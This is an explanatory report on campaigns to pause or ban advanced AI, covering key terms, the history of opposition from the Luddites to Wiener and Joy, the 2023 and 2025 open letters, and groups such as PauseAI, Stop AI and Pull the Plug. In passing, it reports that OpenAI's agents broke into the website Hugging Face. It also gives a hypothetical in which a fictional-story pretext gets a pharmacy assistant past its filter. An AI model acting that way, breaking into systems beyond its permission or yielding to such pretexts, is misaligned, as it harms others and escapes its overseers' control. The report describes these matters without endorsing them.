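# Public opposition to advanced AI and the concern about unpredictable failures

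## What is being opposed, and what do the basic terms mean?

On 21 November 2026, hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's office in central London to the Prime Minister's office in Downing Street, carrying placards such as "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat". PauseAI UK, a group that wants to halt development of the most capable AI models, organised the march, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

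Since 2023, some groups have campaigned to pause or ban the most advanced artificial intelligence. One of their main reasons is that a company may build a system to be harmless, test it, release it in good faith, and then find that it does harm in a way nobody foresaw. A marcher named Chris, quoted by Yeni Şafak, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the larger systems until people can do it safely. He considered cyber security an important but separate concern. So the target is narrower than AI as a whole. Defining it more exactly requires a handful of terms, most of which make sense only with some knowledge of how companies build these systems.

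### How developers make a large language model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which is made of a very large number of simple calculating units, arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine what it produces for a given input.

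The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Given "she put the kettle on the", for example, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word in the text is "stove" and the model gave it probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, or about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Trillions of such predictions produce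 a "base model", which can plausibly continue almost any text, including a recipe or a threat.

In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded output and weakens whatever led to a penalised one. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then add software around the model, including a chat window, filters that block harmful requests and answers, and sometimes tools that let it browse the web or run programs. A model that uses such tools with little supervision is called an AI agent.

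Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. In a cash machine, one rule refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, and anyone who reads code can find it, see when it applies, and change it. A developer who wants a language model to refuse requests for poison recipes cannot write such a rule into the model. Instead, she collects requests of that kind, rewards refusals, and lets an algorithm make tiny adjustments to billions of weights. Afterwards the model refuses in tests, but she cannot locate the rule in the network or tell from the weights how the model will respond to a request unlike those she collected. The finished product still has some hand-written parts, such as filters, but the model's own behaviour comes from training. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results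 before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Researchers use *alignment* to mean the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of post-training serves this purpose. Developers' and users' intentions may be bad, so successful alignment would not by itself stop a criminal from using an obedient system.

### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

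A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level keeps rising, a demand that names a fixed level soon goes out of date. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed stopping the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It defined such a model as one that has more than 10^12 parameters (mostly weights), uses more than 10^25 operations in training, or is expected to outperform GPT-4. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) instead asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems".

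Lawmakers tend to prefer a numerical definition, and *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives them a rough measure of capability. Congress Docket, a site that summarises American bills, reports that Senate bill 2938 defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times PauseAI's 2024 figure. Officials can check a count of operations more easily than a claim about intelligence. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, and a count of training operations does not include computation during use.

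*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) places AGI among the speculative constructs that do not exist and may never come about. The two sides may disagree about what the technology can do, or they may just be using different definitions.

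*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but legal texts can define it differently. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to that level. A separate clause adds systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because a system only has to match people to qualify, the ban would also cover AGI. If Brockman is right about Astra, it might even cover a model that is already released. Senate bill 2938 has a stricter definition, which includes superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation. The rest of this report uses "superintelligence"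 in the stronger sense of AI that greatly exceeds people.

### Pause, conditional pause and ban

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training more capable models, which ends when stated conditions are met. Older and specialised models stay in use. PauseAI, for example, exempts image recognition for diagnosing cancer. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, asked for a six-month pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* explains that this applied only to frontier training runs by the largest developers. PauseAI sets no end date and wants a pause to last until people know how to build more capable models safely and can keep them under democratic control.

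A *ban* is a prohibition with no planned end, usually of AGI or superintelligence rather than all AI. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

In practice campaigners blur "pause" and "ban". PauseAI's *FAQ* calls for "a ban on more powerful general AI systems" until developers can build provably safe AI, which is a pause under the definitions above. But PauseAI also concedes in its 2024 proposal that the alignment problem may have no solution, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems, which would make the pause a ban. Whether a proposal amounts to a pause or a ban depends on its exit condition and on who decides that developers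 have met it.

PauseAI accepts that companies and countries will not risk their competitive advantage by halting for long while others carry on. A *conditional pause*, in which one company promises to halt if its main rivals do the same, is meant to address this. At an earlier London march, in February 2026, protesters asked the heads of the leading companies only to support a pause publicly, not to promise one. They wanted this as a first step towards binding international regulation (PauseAI, 2026).

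"Conditional" is also used in another sense. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would pause AI once public safety institutes judge its risks unacceptable, whatever rival companies do.

A *data-centre moratorium* is a temporary halt to building or approving the large computing sites that AI runs on. It limits construction, but a company that cannot build in one state may still train a more capable model in another.

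### "Harmless by design" and "failure without warning"

A system is *harmless by design* if its makers built and trained it with the intention that it do no harm. The term describes only their intent. For example, a pharmacy chain might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. The developers train it on approved leaflets, reward it for referring doubtful cases to a pharmacist, and add a filter against dangerous advice. That assistant is harmless by design, even if a customer later follows its advice and is poisoned.

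*Failure without warning* is harmful behaviour that occurs with no usable sign of it in the system's design or pre-release tests. Suppose the assistant answers thousands of test questions correctly, many of them about children. Three weeks after release, it recommends an adult dose for a small boy, and engineers discover that it does this whenever the customer's message mentions a birthday. No tester had thought of birthdays, and nothing in the design suggested that mentioning one would affect the answer.

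A sign is "usable" if it points to the particular behaviour closely enough for the makers to correct it or guard against it. Everyone in the field knows that language models sometimes give misleading advice, but that knowledge would not have led anyone to the problem with birthdays. Someone could still argue that the general knowledge is reason enough to keep such a product off the market. That argument is about how much risk to accept, and it would apply even if no failure ever came as a surprise.

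Three other kinds of harm look similar from the outside. One is *misuse*, in which a person intends the harm. For example, a man tells a pharmacy's AI assistant that he is writing a crime novel, learns the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and poisons his neighbour with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates malicious use from malfunctions. The two can overlap, since the developers may not have foreseen the trick that got past the assistant's filter, but the poisoning would not have happened without a person who intended it.

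A *known defect that the company shipped anyway* is one that testing found before release. For example, testers report that an AI assistant confuses two drugs with similar names about once in 500 answers, and managers release it on schedule because a competitor is about to launch. The company knew about the risk, but a customer who receives the wrong drug had no warning.

A *foreseen risk that came true* is a problem that the developers anticipated and accepted but had not observed before release. For example, the developers write in their risk assessment that some people will consult the assistant instead of a doctor. They add a notice and judge the remaining danger acceptable. Months later, a customer with chest pains reads the assistant's advice on indigestion, stays at home, and dies.

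Under this definition, whether a failure came without warning depends on the tests the makers actually ran, so a company that tests for an afternoon will have more failures without warning than one that tests for a year. A failure can therefore come without warning and still be the result of negligence. Outsiders will often struggle to classify a real incident, because the evidence of what a company knew is in its own records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated.

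### The dispute over the label "anti-AI"

In November 2025 the newsletter Transformer published a guide now titled *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Readers who identified themselves as PauseAI members objected to the term "anti-AI". One asked for a new title, saying the label misrepresented the group. Another wrote that PauseAI is "anti-AGI", which they considered completely different, and that the people who call it anti-AI are usually lobbyists for the big technology companies. On 28 November Transformer updated the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI.

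PauseAI's stated demands support the objection. In its FAQ, the group says that almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal, as would most future models, and that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence at all in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but on the book's website they answer "No" to the question "Are you anti-technology?" They call superintelligence a very unusual case and list technologies they champion, including nuclear energy.

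Both critics of the movement and others use the label "anti-AI". *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a critical letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an "anti-AI coalition" that looks for arguments to slow AI progress. Its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction, despite disagreeing deeply with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message works. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's account of the February 2026 march, describes possible foundations for "a mass anti-AI movement".

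The description was roughly accurate for part of that crowd. PauseAI had organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group, and Transformer's reporter met several protesters who doubted that most people need AI tools at all. A musician named Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. But Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, a call to a further London march on 5 December 2026, asks for regulation and democratic oversight rather than abolition. It lists surveillance, misinformation, the taking of copyrighted work and damage to the environment. These are complaints about products people use now, whereas PauseAI mainly fears systems that do not yet exist.

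Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single referent, and that speakers switch between a computing method, a chatbot, a data centre and an imagined future machine without noticing. They point to protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots consume. On this view, a march against "AI" has no clear target, and a law against "AI" must fail. PauseAI's preferred label reduces the ambiguity by making clear which systems the group would leave alone, but the argument over whether Astra counts as AGI shows that some ambiguity remains. That may be one reason why written proposals rely on counts of training operations instead.

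In this report, "opposition to advanced AI" refers to the groups that want to pause or ban frontier models, AGI or superintelligence. The much wider backlash against data centres, automation at work and the use of artists' material has its own causes and many more supporters. The report covers that backlash only where it affects these groups, by bringing them allies and votes or by damaging their reputation, as when activists whom Luccioni and LaCroix describe as "anti-AI" threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam.

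## Where did organised opposition to machine intelligence come from?

Opposition to machine intelligence has two origins. One is opposition to industrial machinery. In March 1811, raiders broke into a manufacturer's shop in Arnold, near Nottingham, and smashed its knitting frames. They called themselves Luddites, after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who in the story took a hammer to his own frame, and who probably never existed. Their name is still an insult for anyone who objects to a new technology. The other origin, behind the argument about unforeseen failures, is scientists' warnings that a machine can carry out its instructions exactly and still do harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised both concerns. He wrote in the 1940s about machines displacing workers and in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong goal.

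### The Luddites and Samuel Butler

The Luddites were skilled textile workers. As Djangi (2025) explains in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, the new machinery let factory owners do without craftsmen, and many hired children instead. At one factory in Cromford, children made up two-thirds of a workforce of 2,000. The craftsmen complained of lower wages, shoddy goods and losing control of their working day. According to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), they first appealed to employers in letters to the Nottingham newspapers, and only later sent threats and broke machines. Even then, they chose frames that directly threatened skilled work.

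The government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine-breaking a capital offence. In January 1813 a commission in York sentenced 17 Luddites to hang. The Luddites were right to fear for their trades, since Britain had 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and only 7,000 about sixty years later. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion and calls himself a Luddite, blames the later caricature on the state, which had influence over many newspapers and presented the rebels as backward-looking fools. People still use "Luddite" as an insult. In 2026 David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, dismissed the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

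Djangi writes that PauseAI continues the Luddite tradition, which is partly right because PauseAI lists economic harm among its concerns. But PauseAI mainly fears machines that nobody can control, whereas the Luddites of 1811 objected to machines because of what they did under their owners' control.

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, imagined machines as rivals to people in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", applies the theory of evolution to machinery. It describes the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, with machines selected for their usefulness to people. Butler argued that people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" and will one day depend on them as horses and dogs depend on people, probably quite comfortably.

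Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if this was impossible, human servitude to machines had already begun. He was at least partly joking, since he also speculated about courtship between steam engines, but his point about dependence is serious. People come to rely on a technology gradually, and by the time they want to give it up, they may be unable to. Butler's machines take over because they work so well, and he did not discuss error.

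### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought automatic control had turned Butler's metaphor into an immediate problem. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) extended the Luddites' worry to office work, arguing that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and the next would devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions.

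In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) raised a different worry, attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His example was programs that played checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the best score. From time to time it also reviewed the record of past games and reset the weights to those that best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with tactics he might not have foreseen.

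Wiener argued that a designer who leaves the weights to such a procedure no longer understands many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions. Speed makes this worse, because people may work out what a fast machine was doing only after it has finished, and an off switch is little use if nobody knows in time when to press it. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until its unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, and a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules but sacrifice the nation. He concluded that people who cannot intervene had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

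These examples involve no malice or malfunction. The checkers programs were real and support the claim that designers lose track of how a learning machine makes decisions. The disasters were invented, and an owner who considered demand would have foreseen the surplus of bottles. Even so, Wiener had connected the two ideas on which the modern argument rests, that training hides a machine's reasoning from its makers and that a slightly wrong goal can be ruinous. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, notes how strongly the paper overlaps with the forum's own themes.

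Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, objected on moral grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a therapist, even if computers could perform them, because the tasks call for human wisdom and compassion. He also warned that institutions still relied on many large programs that no one understood any longer.

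In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten to make humans an endangered species. He worried most about self-replication, because something that copies itself can turn one mistake into many. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. Joy dated his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that such developments were inevitable and instead recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

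### Why no campaign followed, and what changed in 2013

Of these writers, Wiener came closest to organising anything. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described his decision to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". He took his warning to the labour unions, where one or two senior people in the CIO, an American union federation, were sympathetic, but it went no further. Wiener concluded that union officials knew about wages and shop-floor disputes but were unprepared for questions about the future of labour itself. He also had little to ask of them, because he believed that suppressing the technology would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He hoped for an informed public rather than a ban.

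Weizenbaum and Joy had no better basis for a movement. Weizenbaum appealed mainly to the conscience of his fellow scientists. Joy made a demand, but it covered whole fields of research, and no organisation backed it. The danger was also hard to see, which probably mattered more. The Luddites organised because machines were already taking their work. But few readers in 1960 had seen a program play checkers, and nobody in 2000 had seen a self-copying robot outside a laboratory. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people could try a language model.

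By then campaigners had a model to copy. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Several of its leaders had worked on the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. This time they asked governments to ban a weapon before armies widely used it. They also narrowed their target from "robots" to one function, took their demand to United Nations disarmament meetings, and recruited AI researchers to vouch that the danger was real. In 2015 FLI, which later wrote the pause letter, supported the cause with an open letter from AI researchers.

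The model has not yet produced a treaty. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiations that November.

### The three statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned to language models with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March but reached the public about six days later. FLI asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI justified the pause by citing a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their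 creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

The letter makes three different claims, about understanding, predicting and controlling AI systems, without arguing for them separately. An engineer may not understand why a model gives an answer but still predict from tests that it will, and a company may control a system it cannot predict by limiting what the system can access.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the text, also signed. By May 2026 the count was over 30,000, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with two authors from FLI.

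The letter's launch went badly in some respects. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that the early list included false signatures, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI said that someone had shared the letter before its planned release, and it tightened its checks. Critics also noted that the Musk Foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI replied that a limit on training compute could serve as the threshold.

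No laboratory paused in 2023. FLI had suggested that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. Appealing to all of them at once did not remove that pressure. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments held summits and drafted rules but did not impose the moratorium.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 it published a single sentence calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or a law, and it set no deadline. The stated purpose of Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it on the first day, as Roose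 (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The executives' names gave the statement its force but also made people suspicious. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that this was a marketing ploy, since a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising that power. But many of the signatories were professors with no product to sell. The statement required little of the executives, who could sign it and carry on training AI models.

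PauseAI, founded that same spring, also demanded a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition is met. These conditions make the proposal closer to a pause than to a ban. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

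The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the statement on 22 October 2025, and it had more than 15,000 signatures that day. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from about the end of the month, puts the total at almost 65,000. FLI's list of open letters later showed 134,015, while a copy of the statement's own site shows 71,390. The two counts may come from different dates.

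The range of signatories was new. FLI's web version of the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but FLI's announcements list none of those companies' chief executives.

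Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) stressed this ideological spread and noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 letter. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

### Did the letters distract from present harms?

Some of the sharpest criticism in 2023 came from researchers whom FLI had cited in support. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. In a reply published on 31 March by the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research organisation, they accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds directs attention to imagined risks and shifts blame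 from the builders to the machine. The harms they said companies were already causing were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The four researchers wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

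FLI replied the same day. It called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", said it had supported rules against them, including the EU's AI Act, and argued that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". FLI's staff wrote the reply and did not claim to speak for the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and signed its statement, replied similarly in May that industry and governments should "also" confront the threat to human existence as they deal with immediate risks.

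The critics overstated their case when they wrote that FLI's letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which the critics welcomed, and for liability when AI causes harm. Their criticism was more justified for the letter's central demand, because a halt to training models beyond GPT-4 would have left every existing product on the market, with whatever harm it was causing.

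Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but concern about present harms persisted and remained greater, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. This is evidence against the charge that such warnings distract ordinary readers. But Gebru and her colleagues were at least as concerned with regulators, and an experiment with headlines cannot measure how a legislature divides its time.

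## Which groups campaign against advanced AI, and how do they act?

Since the spring of 2023, a handful of organisations have asked their supporters to go beyond signing open letters by lobbying legislators, marching past company offices and, in a few cases, breaking the law and accepting arrest. Some of these groups want a temporary halt, some want a permanent ban, and one wants neither. They disagree about methods at least as much as about aims.

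### PauseAI and the break with Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the group's name, and the institute has since become its largest single funder. PauseAI summarises its proposal as "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". An international agency would decide when training could resume.

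PauseAI is a federation of national groups, active in 17 countries as of October 2026. A central body, PauseAI Global, gives new groups their initial funding and coordinates protests across borders. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and former machine-learning engineer.

Joseph Miller runs PauseAI UK, and suspended his doctorate at Oxford to do so. The group spends about £100,000 a year. In the first half of 2026 it had money only until the end of June and was looking for donors. Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. They write to MPs, hand out leaflets and organise marches. In October 2025 they screened in Parliament a documentary about a Californian AI bill, to an audience that included two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

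PauseAI US is a separate organisation founded by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare. In April 2026 she brought supporters to Washington to demonstrate on Capitol Hill and meet members of Congress. She says the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody can associate it with extreme views.

People seem to join these groups more because of news about AI than because of the groups' own recruiting. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a copy of a Guardian report from October 2026, gives PauseAI's figures for volunteer sign-ups. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week in September when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.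 Signing up takes little effort, so these figures are a better measure of alarm than of commitment.

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and two members, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, would not accept that. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience, and in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he met Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over the idea of direct action. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024.

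Stop AI wants a permanent, international ban. Some reporters say the ban would cover AI in general, and others say AGI and superintelligence. At its press conferences, the group has called for a full stop to AGI and superintelligence. The group is small, and its events in San Francisco draw about 20 people, most of them wearing red. In April 2026 it had five joint leaders.

Stop AI has also confronted people who share its fears. Transformer reports that in February 2025 one of the group's protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much research on AI risk. He verbally abused the speaker, who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic. Two months later, a protester began shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. Stop AI regards much of the AI safety field as an accomplice of the AI companies, and one of its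 best-known supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is a prominent critic of effective altruism.

### The lobbyists and the letter-writers

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. Its staff approach legislators directly and pay for advertising, including a blimp that flew over the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the group holds no demonstrations. Transformer calls it the most professionalised of the groups and says its most notable achievement is a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and Lords.

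ControlAI shares Stop AI's suspicion of the wider field. Its explanation of its strategy includes more than 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of work on AI safety. Transformer's guide to the movement is detailed and hard to replace, but its journalists depend on money from two of the parties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.

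The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, writes open letters and lobbies governments. It also gives grants that support people who march, so it can back protests without having to organise them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000, worked on the mathematics of alignment for most of its history. In 2024 it moved most of its effort into policy and public communication because it was pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Its best-known publication is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI also drafts treaties that would halt work towards superintelligence, and PauseAI UK relies on organisations like it for the details of enforcement.

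### The groups that arrived in 2025 and 2026

Unlike these groups, Pull the Plug campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI rather than a halt. Harry Atkinson, who used to edit stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025 and launched it in January 2026. Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls on the British government to pay for binding assemblies and carry out their decisions. In such an assembly, a jury of ordinary people hears from experts and then decides. If the government refuses, the group says it will organise an assembly itself, although a privately run assembly could not bind anyone.

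An assembly might vote for a ban or for more AI in hospitals. Someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everybody can hardly be content with whichever it chose. Pull the Plug's grievance, however, is that a few American companies make the decisions. Transformer notes that earlier movements on climate and economics made the same demand and rarely got far with it.

About 300 people had joined the group by October 2026, most of them between 20 and 40. Organisers said that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry was backing it. The group favours disruptive protest. In September 2026 a member stood on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and told the speakers that, at best, the men in charge of the technology were "completely incompetent". A clip of the protest got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Some weeks later four activists went to a dinner where an executive of the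 chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff or guests wrestled them out. One of the four, a 28-year-old bartender, had never done anything like it before.

In the United States, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, organised Stop the AI Race. The group marches to company offices to demand that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing. In 2025, Trazzi had asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped.

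David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to "inform and organize the public" about risks to society as a whole. Its mission statement does not commit it to any particular law. Krueger has urged people to take direct, non-violent action. Stop AI's press coordinator calls Evitable loosely affiliated with her group.

| Group | Demand | Type of demand | Main tactics |
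|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Halt the training of the most powerful general systems until it is safe and under democratic control | Pause | Lobbying, lawful protest |
| Stop the AI Race | Chief executives publicly commit to pausing | Pause; conditional in Trazzi's 2025 version | Lawful protest |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Pause, by its exit conditions | Open letters, lobbying, grants |
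| MIRI | Halt work towards superintelligence by treaty | Ban or very long pause | Books, draft treaties, briefings |
| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence | Ban | Lobbying, advertising |
| Stop AI | Permanently and internationally ban AGI and superintelligence | Ban | Blockades, hunger strikes, demonstrations |
| Pull the Plug | Hold binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Citizens' assembly | Marches, disruption of industry events |
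| Evitable | Organise the public against large-scale risks | No fixed policy | Public information, support for direct action |

Groups with more drastic demands do not always use more drastic tactics. ControlAI and Stop AI want nearly the same law, but ControlAI briefs legislators, while Stop AI has chained a door shut. Pull the Plug disrupts dinners to press for the mildest demand in the table.

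### How many people march?

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI counted more than 300 people, and Pull the Plug counted 500. Both numbers may be right, because Transformer reported a peak of about 300, while Pull the Plug counted everyone who came during the day, including those at the discussion afterwards. Miller says the 300 figure is uncertain because this was his first crowd that nobody could see all at once.

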